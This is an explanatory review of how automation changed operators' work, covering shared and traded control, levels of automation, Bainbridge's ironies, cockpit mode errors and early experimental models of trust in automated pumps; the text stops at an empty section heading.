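# From controller to teammate: how automation changed the work of pilots, drivers and surgeons

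## The ways a person and a machine can divide control

Human–automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that do part of a job by themselves, such as an airliner's autopilot, the systems that steer and brake a car, and the robotic arms in an operating theatre. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined automation as a machine, usually a computer, doing something that a person used to do. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses the same definition. The operator, here a pilot, driver or surgeon, is the person who works with the machine and is responsible for the task.

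Many of the field's basic terms come from work in the 1960s and 1970s on robots in space and under the sea. Operators could not guide some of these robots movement by movement, because signals took too long to arrive or the cameras showed too little. Nobody could yet build a robot to do the work alone, so engineers looked for something in between. Janssen, Donker and colleagues, in *History and future of human-automation interaction*, reviewed fifty years of articles in one of the field's journals. They found that automation had spread into work where a late or wrong action can be disastrous, into machines that sense and act in the physical world, and into the hands of people with no professional training. A car that steers itself fits all three descriptions, and its simplest task, staying in a lane, is enough to show how control can be divided.

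### One lane, five arrangements

In manual control, a person makes every control movement. A driver keeping a car in its lane on a motorway watches the road, notices when the car drifts and turns the wheel back, over and over. Power steering does not change this, and neither would replacing the steering column with an electronic link, because the driver still does all the steering. A surgeon whose instruments copy hand movements made at a console across the room is also in manual control.

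A driver who switches on a system that follows the lane lines with a camera and steers is using supervisory control. The driver sets the goal (this lane, this speed), watches the road and the display, and steps in when the car drifts. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a 1967 article on remote robots by the engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan. A robot under supervisory control had to reach only some goals by itself, while a person chose the intermediate goals and put them in order. In the car, supervising takes less manual work than steering but at least as much visual attention.

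Over a whole journey, the same equipment provides traded control, in which the driver and the machine take turns steering. The driver hands the steering to the system on the open motorway, takes it back at roadworks, and hands it over again afterwards. A button press often starts the exchange, but de Winter and colleagues list other triggers: the car reaches a certain place on the map, a sensor detects signs that the driver is distracted, or an emergency leaves no time to press a button. The moment when the operator resumes control is called the takeover.

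Supervisory and traded control overlap, since a driver who has handed over the steering will usually have to supervise it. But if the system could recognise every situation that needs a person, and warn the driver early enough, the driver could stop supervising and read a book between takeovers. Abbink and colleagues consider this freedom the main attraction of trading control. Such reliable warning is hard to achieve, because the system's limits shift with the weather, the traffic and the state of the road markings.

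In shared control, the driver and the machine steer at the same time. The driver's hands stay on the wheel while a motor in the steering column pushes it gently towards the middle of the lane, and the driver can follow the push or resist it. Engineers call this haptic shared control because each party's input reaches the other as a force. In another version, which doesn't use these forces, a computer blends the driver's steering with its own and sends the result to the tyres, so the driver may not feel what the computer has added. Abbink and colleagues object that this design gives the computer the final say, which is awkward when the driver needs to overrule it.

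In the last arrangement, the machine decides more. The car comes up behind a slow lorry, chooses to change lanes without being asked, and explains on a screen that the vehicle ahead is slower and the next lane is clear. The driver can let it happen, veto it, or tell the car to stay in its lane because the exit is a kilometre away. Each depends on the other, because the car tracks the gaps on all sides better than the driver does and the driver has information about the trip that the car lacks. Researchers call this human–autonomy teaming. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022) write in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that it requires a common goal, interdependent work, and a machine that has its own role and some capacity to direct itself.

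The message on the screen is an example of explainability, and the driver's veto is an example of directability. The glossary in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, defines explainability as support for understanding the reasoning behind a system's action. It defines directability as the ability to influence another party's behaviour and be open to influence in return. People disagree about whether a car with both features is a teammate or a tool with a good display, since explaining a lane change on a screen is not obviously collaboration.

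One car can combine several of these arrangements at once. In an example from De Winter and colleagues, a driver shares the steering with a haptic wheel but works the pedals alone, so steering is shared and speed is manual. If the driver turns on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the vehicle in front, steering is still shared but speed is now traded. It therefore makes little sense to ask who controls the car without specifying the function and the time. The National Academies similarly treat three things as separate design choices: how much authority the machine has over a function, when it has that authority, and how finely the work is divided.

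### What counts as shared control

The distinction between sharing and trading control goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated vehicles and arms that also introduced a well-known ten-level scale of automation. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. A computer that shares control can relieve the operator by making the work easier, or extend the operator by making it possible to do things the operator otherwise could not. A computer that has received control in a trade can replace the operator or serve as a backup in case the operator fails.

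This distinction is about timing and does not define "the same task". Sheridan elsewhere described shared control as a person supervising some variables and directly controlling others. By that description, a driver who steers by hand while cruise control holds the speed is sharing control of the car. But one could equally well treat steering and keeping speed as two tasks, each with a single party in charge, in which case no control is shared.

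Abbink and colleagues wanted a definition that would settle such cases. On their account, person and machine share control only if they act together, in step, within one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. Each clause of this rules something out:

- A lane-departure warning is not shared control. The buzzer helps the driver to perceive the drift, but the driver alone decides what to do and turns the wheel. Advice from a decision aid fails for the same reason.
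- A stability system is not shared control if it works faster than any person could. Some military aircraft are aerodynamically unstable, and a computer makes rapid corrections to keep them flying. The pilot is busy at the same moment, but with a different task, and could not take over the computer's.
- Traded control is out because the two parties do not act in step.

The definition fits lane keeping well, because driver and machine can each hold a lane alone on a good road, and with a haptic wheel they do it together. Abbink and colleagues also want to include exoskeletons and robotic prostheses that let people exceed their physical limits, but the wearer could have done the task alone only under a generous reading of "ideal circumstances". Automatic emergency braking is also hard to classify. De Winter and colleagues first list it as traded control that the machine initiates. Later in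 the same article, Abbink, arguing for haptic shared control, sets it apart from the debate because it acts only when a collision is less than about a second away and no driver could do its job.

The stricter definition hasn't settled usage either. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 on shared control or "shared autonomy", terms they treat as interchangeable. They classed 12 of the papers as using traded control and 14 as using supervisory control. Readers have to check an experiment's set-up to learn what the operator did, since the label in the title may not make it clear.

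The label matters because sharing control and trading it put the operator in different positions. A driver with both hands on a haptic wheel feels a wrong correction as it begins, while a driver who has handed over the steering must first notice that something is wrong and then work out what. Abbink and colleagues therefore expect sharing to keep people more aware of what the machine is doing and where its limits are. But they acknowledged in 2018 that solid evidence was missing. Most researchers, including themselves, had only compared shared control with manual driving, in the conditions it was designed for. Such tests show little about what happens when the machine reaches its limits, which is where the advantage of sharing is supposed to appear.

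### Automation and autonomy

An ordinary lane-keeping system is automation, because engineers fixed in advance what it does and the driver decides when it operates. Autonomy, as O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues use the word, involves some self-government. A car that moves out to pass a lorry has some autonomy because it selects the manoeuvre, although it doesn't choose the destination.

Writers do not distinguish very strictly between automation and autonomy. The National Academies' glossary defines "flexible autonomy" as automation whose level can change over time. By contrast, McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, defines autonomous technology as independent of human control, which excludes any car whose driver can override it. It seems best to treat autonomy as a matter of degree and to judge it for each decision separately. A machine is then autonomous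 to the extent that it, rather than the operator, chooses what to do next. By this definition, a car that carries out many driving tasks but makes almost none of the decisions is highly automated but barely autonomous.

### Trust, reliance and awareness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, separate trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude. A person who trusts a machine expects it to serve their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the system on or following its advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, so whether a driver uses a system does not reliably show whether they trust it. A driver who trusts a lane-keeping system may still steer by hand on a two-minute trip because switching it on is not worth the effort. A driver who doubts the system may leave it running at the end of a long day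 because they are tired.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is, but a match on average is not enough. Suppose the system hardly ever loses the lane on a dry motorway but often loses it at roadworks, and a driver trusts it moderately everywhere. That trust may be about right when averaged over the journey, but it is too low on the open motorway and too high at the roadworks. Lee and See would say that the driver's trust has poor resolution, since large changes in what the machine can do produce only small changes in trust.

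Misuse is relying on a machine when one should not, as when the driver checks a phone while the car steers through the roadworks. Disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. If one in a thousand movements towards the lane edge is dangerous, a warning that catches every dangerous one and sounds for only 2 per cent of the harmless ones will still give about twenty false alarms for each true one. The driver may well switch it off.

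In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) describe calibrated trust as evident when people neither misuse nor disuse a system. That is a little too simple if trust and reliance are different things. A tired driver may have perfectly calibrated doubts about a system and still misuse it by leaving it on. Good calibration makes sensible reliance more likely, but time pressure, workload and fatigue also affect what people do.

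To judge when to step in, the operator needs situation awareness, which means noticing what matters, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. In an example from De Winter and colleagues, an aware driver sees that another car's front wheel is turned, realises that the car might pull out, and expects to have to brake. Automation can reduce this awareness, because a driver who doesn't have to steer tends to look at the road less. But it can also improve awareness. De Winter and colleagues point to studies in which drivers with a reason to stay attentive were more aware of their surroundings when the car drove, probably because they had attention to spare. The effect therefore depends largely on what people do with the attention that automation frees. Janssen and colleagues cite a review in which drivers with assistance systems were more likely to spend it on something other than driving.

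In each arrangement beyond manual control, the driver makes fewer unaided movements and has more to judge, such as whether the car has drifted too far, whether the pressure on the wheel is right, and whether the reason on the screen is a good one. Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse of automation" for automating functions without regard for the people involved, and warned that it tends to leave the operator with whatever the machine does not do. Their warning applies with more force once the machine also selects the manoeuvres, because earlier machines left judgement to people. As machines take over more of that judgement, it becomes less clear what remains for the operator to do and how the operator can know when to depend on the machine.

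## How operators became supervisors, 1951 to 1995

### Fitts's lists

Psychologists first tried to decide which tasks to leave to the operator by asking what people do better than machines. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) drew up two lists for the American authorities planning a new air traffic control system. They concluded that people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

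Designers broke a job into functions, used the lists to give each function to the person or the machine, whichever did it better, and built the system accordingly. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, describe this one-time, static allocation as typical of the field after the Second World War. The method works only if the abilities of people and machines stay much the same, and if taking one function away from a person leaves the rest of that person's job unchanged.

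Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and several entries in the list's human column, including inductive reasoning, no longer belong there. De Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that by 1962 Fitts was calling the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He argued that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a machine to do it at least as well. A function might therefore be in the human column only because psychologists did not yet understand how people perform it.

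The idea that automating one task leaves the rest of the job unchanged lasted longer. Critics call it the substitution myth, because a machine that replaces a person at one task also changes the tasks around it. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They argue that designers do tend to automate what machines do better, and that the rival theories, which stress cooperation between person and machine, offer no explicit way to decide whether to automate a particular function. This is a reasonable defence of the list as a prediction of what designers will automate, but it doesn't show that a person can do the job made up of the remaining functions.

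Fitts and colleagues saw this problem more clearly than many people who later used their lists. They advised great caution about having a system run automatically while a person watched, ready to take over. People with little to do for long periods become inattentive, and a controller can't make a sensible decision in an emergency without having followed the traffic for some time beforehand. Even starting to respond takes time. In flight tests they cited, experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls.

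They proposed that machines monitor people, much as railways already used automatic equipment to guard against collisions. But they also said their low opinion of human monitoring was a hypothesis that still needed testing in real workplaces. They warned against the reverse arrangement, but over the next few decades engineers mostly built systems in which people monitored machines.

### Control across a delay

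Soon after the Second World War, the Argonne National Laboratory in the United States developed mechanical arms that copied an operator's hand movements, so people could handle radioactive material from outside a sealed room. Electrical links and television later let the operator sit much further away. But a radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth would see the result of each movement more than two and a half seconds after making it. This delay gave engineers a good reason to build remote manipulators that an operator could supervise instead of controlling every movement.

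Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put delays of this kind between the operator's control and the mechanical hand. Without being told to, most operators moved, stopped, waited to see the result, and moved again. This strategy works, but the total time is roughly the time without a delay plus one delay for every wait. If a job takes 20 seconds without a delay and needs ten waits, a three-second delay adds about 30 seconds. Delicate work is slowed most because it needs the most waits. Sending forces back to the operator's hand doesn't help, because a force that arrives late on the hand working the control makes the system unstable, as Sheridan explains in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*.

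Ferrell and Sheridan's solution, supervisory control, was to put the fast reactions at the far end. The work then runs in two loops.

The slow loop includes the operator, who chooses a goal and enters it into a computer in the control room. The computer translates the goal and sends it to the remote site. Pictures and reports come back after the delay. The operator compares them with the goal, then lets the work continue, changes the instructions, or takes over by hand.

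A second computer at the remote site runs the fast loop. It reads the arm's sensors, compares the readings with its instructions, moves the motors, and reads the sensors again. These signals avoid the communication delay, so the gripper can tighten on a slipping object without waiting for the operator. The local loop is useful even when there is no delay, because a computer can react faster than a person.

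In *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan (1979) describe a system of this kind at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. To teach it to remove a nut from a bolt, the operator placed the mechanical hand on the nut, set the strength of the grip, gave the hand half a turn, and recorded each step by pressing a button. The operator then added a test in which the arm pulled on the nut. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the hand let go, returned to its starting position and turned again. The computer could repeat this until the nut came free. Brooks and Sheridan found that computer control made remote manipulation more effective.

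The operator could interrupt at any time by pulling on the control arm. But by then the mechanical arm had moved and the control arm had not, so their positions had to match again before manual control could resume. The designer had to solve this takeover as a separate problem, even in such a simple system.

### Ten levels of automation

Once a computer could act between instructions, designers needed a way to describe how much they had handed over to it. The ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report can be paraphrased as follows:

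1. The person does the whole job up to the point of turning it over to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
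7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 nothing happens without the operator's approval, so an inattentive operator holds up the work. At level 6 the action goes ahead unless the operator objects, even if the operator isn't paying attention. A car that announces a lane change and gives the driver a few seconds to veto it is at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told, so the scale measures both authority and communication. Engineers later drew up separate sets of levels for driving automation and surgical robots.

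### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the US National Research Council described supervisory jobs that gave people great responsibility but little to do. The same year, in *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called such work "very boring but very responsible" and explained why people might be unable to do it well. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument has five main steps.

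Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. This removes the easy parts of the work and leaves the operator with the hard parts that the designers could not automate, an outcome that Parasuraman and Riley later warned about. The operator must also watch the machine and step in when it fails.

Second, the hard parts require skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner, and then have difficulty telling whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of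 people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

Third, operators need time to understand the current state of a process. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm does not have that time.

Fourth, people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth as showing that, after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

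Fifth, the computer is used because it can make certain decisions faster than a person can, or take more into account. The operator therefore can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should determine whether the result is accepted.

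An operator who takes over in an emergency therefore needs more skill than usual and probably has less. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice. The argument is weaker where operators often have to intervene. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators get plenty of experience in a plant with frequent alarms.

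She also cited research by Ephrath and Young showing that automation sometimes improves performance. People controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex. An autopilot is probably most useful when the pilot has several other things to do.

Some of Bainbridge's remedies were simple. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Shutdown could be automatic where it was cheap and safe, which it is not for an aircraft in flight. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because an automatic controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. She rejected the idea of making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Trust in automation soon became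 a research subject of its own.

Her analysis has lasted well. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persisted. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extended the idea to training, procedures and design, arguing that these standard remedies can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

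### How much skill people lose

For a long time, there was little evidence that automation erodes skill. Fitts and colleagues suggested in 1951 that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some ability to fly by hand, but they offered this as an illustration. The studies Bainbridge cited compared new operators with experienced ones, which shows how much skill matters but not how quickly it fades. In 1998, according to de Winter and Dodou, a panel of specialists on air traffic control was still calling for urgent research on the question.

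A later experiment with airline pilots suggests that some skills are much more vulnerable than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported how 16 pilots performed in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

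The study was small and did not follow the same pilots over the years, but it suggests that a few hand-flown landings may not be enough to keep a pilot in practice. Pilots may also need to practise thinking ahead of the aircraft while the automation flies it.

### Mode errors

Bainbridge was mostly concerned with what happens when automation fails. Pilots of the new computerised airliners also got into trouble when automation was working as designed, because they misunderstood which mode it was in. Janssen and colleagues explain that a machine's mode determines how it responds to the user and to changes around it. For example, a car slows down for the vehicle in front in adaptive cruise control but not in ordinary cruise control. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one.

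Confusion between two descent modes may have contributed to the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992. Pilots could use a single knob to set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. In angle mode, a display of "-3.3" meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute at the aircraft's approach speed. In vertical speed mode, "-33" meant 3,300 feet a minute.

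The aircraft descended at about the higher rate and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. French investigators could not establish with certainty why the descent was so steep, but one of their main explanations was that the crew had meant to set an angle while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode. If so, the autopilot correctly followed the setting the crew had entered. The airline had not fitted a ground-proximity warning system, the kind of device Fitts and colleagues had in mind when they proposed that machines should monitor people.

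Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots worked with cockpit automation and found that mode problems also occurred outside accidents. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), they argued that automation had changed the kind of mode error people make. On a simple device, the mode changes only when the user changes it, and the typical error is to do the wrong thing. A flight computer can also change mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude, and a pilot who misses the change may err by doing nothing.

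Sarter and Woods put much of the blame on designers who kept adding modes without helping pilots keep track of them. Each new mode gives the pilot another option, but also more to learn and monitor. Showing the active mode on a display is not always enough. At Strasbourg the cockpit displays did show it, but the readings for the two modes differed by a decimal point.

### From one scale to four

The ten-level scale reveals little about such problems, because it reduces informing the operator to whether the computer reports what it did. Critics also object that the scale has a single dimension, from human control to computer control, so any increase in automation looks like a loss of control for the person. But a display that automatically gathers and combines weather data may give a pilot more control over the route by showing more of the choices.

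Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A weather display is highly automated at the first two stages but not at the others. An autopilot that follows a heading chosen by the pilot is highly automated at the last stage but not at the third. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each combination first by its effects on the operator, including workload, situation awareness and loss of skill.

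This answers part of the criticism, since a designer can now automate the analysis without automating the decision. Within each stage, however, giving the machine more authority still leaves the person with less. The model also doesn't fit shared control well, because the person and the machine share the last stage.

The four stages let researchers ask more precisely about the drawbacks of automation. In the article by Hancock and colleagues, Wickens describes the conventional expectation that as machines gain authority and take over later stages, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people understand less of what is happening and cope worse when the machine fails. An experiment by Endsley and Kiris, whose results appear in MITRE's *Automation in Aviation*, fits this pattern. They had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, then made the system fail. People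 who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do, and those who had kept more control during normal operation lost less awareness.

But Wickens also cites work from 2010 in which more automation improved routine performance without necessarily making people worse at handling failures. Clear displays may help, as may training people to expect surprises and understand the automation's logic. How well people handle failures therefore depends partly on the design, not only on the level of automation.

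Other researchers questioned whether the division of work had to be fixed. With adaptive automation, the computer takes on tasks when the operator is busy and gives them back later. Bainbridge describes a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse in which the computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting under manual control, or three with the autopilot on. Parasuraman and Wickens report that later experiments with adaptive automation partly reduced problems with workload, complacency and situation awareness.

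With adaptive automation, the division of work between operator and computer can change during use instead of being fixed by the designers, so the operator has to keep track of it. Bainbridge stressed that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise, she wrote, they face the same problems as a human team without clearly assigned responsibilities.

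## How trust in machines was first measured, 1984 to 2004

### Trust becomes a research question

In February 1983 nine specialists met for two days in Sarasota, Florida, to discuss how to study people who supervise automated systems. Sheridan and Hennessy edited the results for the US National Research Council as *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), which includes a short section on trust.

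Early researchers on trust in machines reasoned that a supervisor can't watch every part of a complex system and has to assume that the lower-level controllers will carry out commands. An operator who doubts this will spend time checking them, and beyond some point will prefer to do the job by hand. This behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems to the operator, whether or not that impression is correct.

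Sheridan and Hennessy listed questions an operator might ask: Can I trust the warning indicators? Will the emergency system work when I need it? Can I push the equipment a bit further? What will happen if we delay maintenance? They thought such judgements concerned both how predictable and how desirable an action's consequences were, because an operator who can't avoid trouble would still want to foresee it.

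They expected new operators to distrust an unfamiliar system, and thought this was usually sensible. But they also cited a 1982 study in which relative novices handed a task to a computer despite seeing evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves. They were also unsure whether seeing how a system worked would make people trust it more. They suggested that measuring trust would help predict what an operator would do, and called for research towards a theory.

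### Muir's model

Bonnie Muir built a theory of trust in machines from two accounts of trust between people. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes how Muir combined them.

In the first account, Barber (1983) describes trust as a set of expectations. The most general is that the natural and social order will persist. People also expect others to perform their roles competently, as a patient expects of a doctor, and to put someone else's interests first when duty requires it. Barber calls this last one fiduciary responsibility.

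The second account, by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), describes how trust develops in close relationships. At first, people trust a partner whose behaviour is predictable. Later they come to see the partner as dependable, which is a judgement about the person rather than particular acts. Eventually they may have faith that the partner will be caring in new situations.

Muir arranged Barber's expectations and Rempel's stages as the rows and columns of a table. In the row for technical competence, an operator would first find a pump's behaviour predictable, then consider the pump dependable, and finally expect it to remain so.

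Muir also put the theory into mathematical form. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the simplest version, in which trust is the sum of expected persistence, expected competence and expected responsibility. Muir recognised that the three might not matter equally, and proposed a second version that weights them and includes their products as extra terms. In a plain sum, enough competence can make up for any lack of responsibility, but the products allow for cases in which it can't.

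A pump has no duties or motives, so it is not obvious what responsibility means for one. Muir and Neville Moray measured it by asking operators how well the pump performed the task it was designed to do, and measured competence by asking how well it performed its function. These are nearly the same question, and when Jieun Lee later gave a Japanese translation of the questionnaire to operators of a similar simulated plant, their answers to the two were strongly correlated (0.79).

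### The milk plant

Muir and Moray tested the theory with a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. Raw milk flowed from a vat through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as finished product, cooler milk was recirculated, and hotter milk was burnt and wasted. The operator tried to produce as much good milk as possible, adjusting the heating by hand and choosing whether to set the pump by hand or leave it on automatic.

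The experimenters then made the pump unreliable. In Jieun Lee's reconstruction of the design, the pump either delivered the flow that the operator or the automatic controller requested, always delivered 10 per cent too much, or varied at random around the target. The display was likewise accurate, consistently wrong or randomly wrong. Each operator ran nine plants, one for each combination of pump and display. After every run, operators rated their trust in the pump on a 100-millimetre line, along with its competence, predictability, dependability and other qualities.

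In *Trust in automation. Part II*, published in 1996, Muir and Moray reported that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Operators used automation they trusted and worked by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Lee and See add that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one. This makes sense because an operator who knows that a pump always delivers 10 per cent too much can ask for less.

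Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of what Muir had predicted. According to Lee and See, this was because operators had read a description of what the automation was for but had hardly seen it work when they started, so they could judge its purpose before its performance.

The order that Muir and Moray found may not be general, however. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students in Japan, a larger group than the original, and analysed the results of the nine who kept the plant running. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. Long, Lee and colleagues then ran two more experiments, reported in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, which supported neither the order Muir had predicted nor the one she and Moray had found.

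The later operators also left the pump on automatic for much more of the time, 63.9 per cent compared with 11.67 per cent in the original study. People may have become more used to automation in the intervening decades, but Lee also suggests that her participants found manual control difficult and lacked confidence in it. Ratings of predictability and dependability were at times so closely related that a regression could not reliably separate their effects. The experiments are better evidence that people trust competent machines than that trust develops in a fixed sequence.

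### How trust falls and recovers

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment that tracked trust from one trial to the next. Participants operated a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to manual or automatic control. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that each participant completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. The experimenters introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40.

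Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after the faults. It did not return to normal on the next trial, even when the fault had gone. Lee and Moray used time-series analysis to describe this lag in what they called a "trust transfer function". As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give it, the equation is:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

Here T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and F indicates whether there was a fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights for performance and faults. The φ terms determine how strongly earlier trials still affect trust, and a(t) is random variation.

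If an operator's trust has settled at 8 out of 10, φ₁ is 0.6, and a fault on one trial takes off 2 points at once, trust falls to 6 on that trial. On each later trial 60 per cent of the remaining loss carries over, so over the next three trials trust recovers to 6.8, about 7.3 and about 7.6. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out the delayed effects of performance and faults, and assumes that the plant otherwise performs as before.

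If the same fault continues, each trial takes off another 2 points while 60 per cent of the previous loss remains. Trust falls to 6, then 4.8, then about 4.1, and levels off at 3. Lee and See report that real operators' trust fell during a lasting fault only until they understood the fault and learned to work around it. The equation can reproduce such a recovery if the plant's performance improves, but it has no term for the operators' understanding of the fault.

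The equation also implies that trust will eventually recover completely after a passing fault, as long as performance does. In the experiment, trust did not fully recover. Lee and See suggest that operators who switched to manual control could no longer see whether the automatic pump was working properly. The equation therefore explains well why trust lags behind events, but explains less completely how people learn about a machine. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also object that it doesn't explain why the influences on trust should simply be added together.

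The stronger response to failure has also appeared in other tasks. Yang and colleagues had 75 people identify pictures they had seen before, with advice from a computer that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 40 trials, and the computer's failures changed their ratings more than its successes did. Trust fell further after a failure if the participant's final answer was wrong, and rose further after a success if the participant had first answered incorrectly without help. People were judging the advice partly by their own results, so a trust rating is an imperfect measure of the machine's reliability.

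### Trust minus self-confidence

Operators deciding whether to use a machine also consider how well they could do the job themselves. John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports four experiments on this with a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the second, operators' use of three automatic controllers varied with the combination of their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A time-series model that included both ratings and each operator's bias for or against automation accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in use. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults.

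Gao and Lee later expressed the idea as a subtraction. In their model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set out, the operator's preference for automation is:

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

P here stands for preference, where in the earlier equation it stood for performance, and SC is self-confidence. An operator whose trust is 6 out of 10 will tend to use the machine if their self-confidence is 4, and to work by hand if it is 8. Trust and self-confidence each move part of the way, at every step, towards what the operator currently believes about the machine's ability or their own:

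T(n) = (1−s)T(n−1) + s·B(n) + ε(n)

B(n) is the belief about the machine's ability, s is the speed of adjustment and ε(n) is random variation. If s is small, the operator may keep using a machine for some time after seeing it fail, or keep avoiding it after it has improved. Self-confidence follows an equation of the same form.

Lee and See describe several findings that fit the idea that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. When a car navigation aid made mistakes, drivers lost more trust in it, and relied on it less, in a city they knew than in one they didn't. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that based its performance on their behaviour and did exactly as well as they did. Students, who were less used to automation than pilots, tended to distrust it. They were also more self-confident than the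 pilots and less willing to give tasks to automation.

Small initial differences in trust can grow. One operator might trust a new controller slightly more than their own skill, and another slightly less. The first would switch it on, see it work and trust it more, while the second would work by hand and learn little about it. After a week they may disagree strongly about the machine. This is more likely with a controller that acts, such as an automatic pump, than with one that only gives information, because people can check advice against the facts without following it.

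### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

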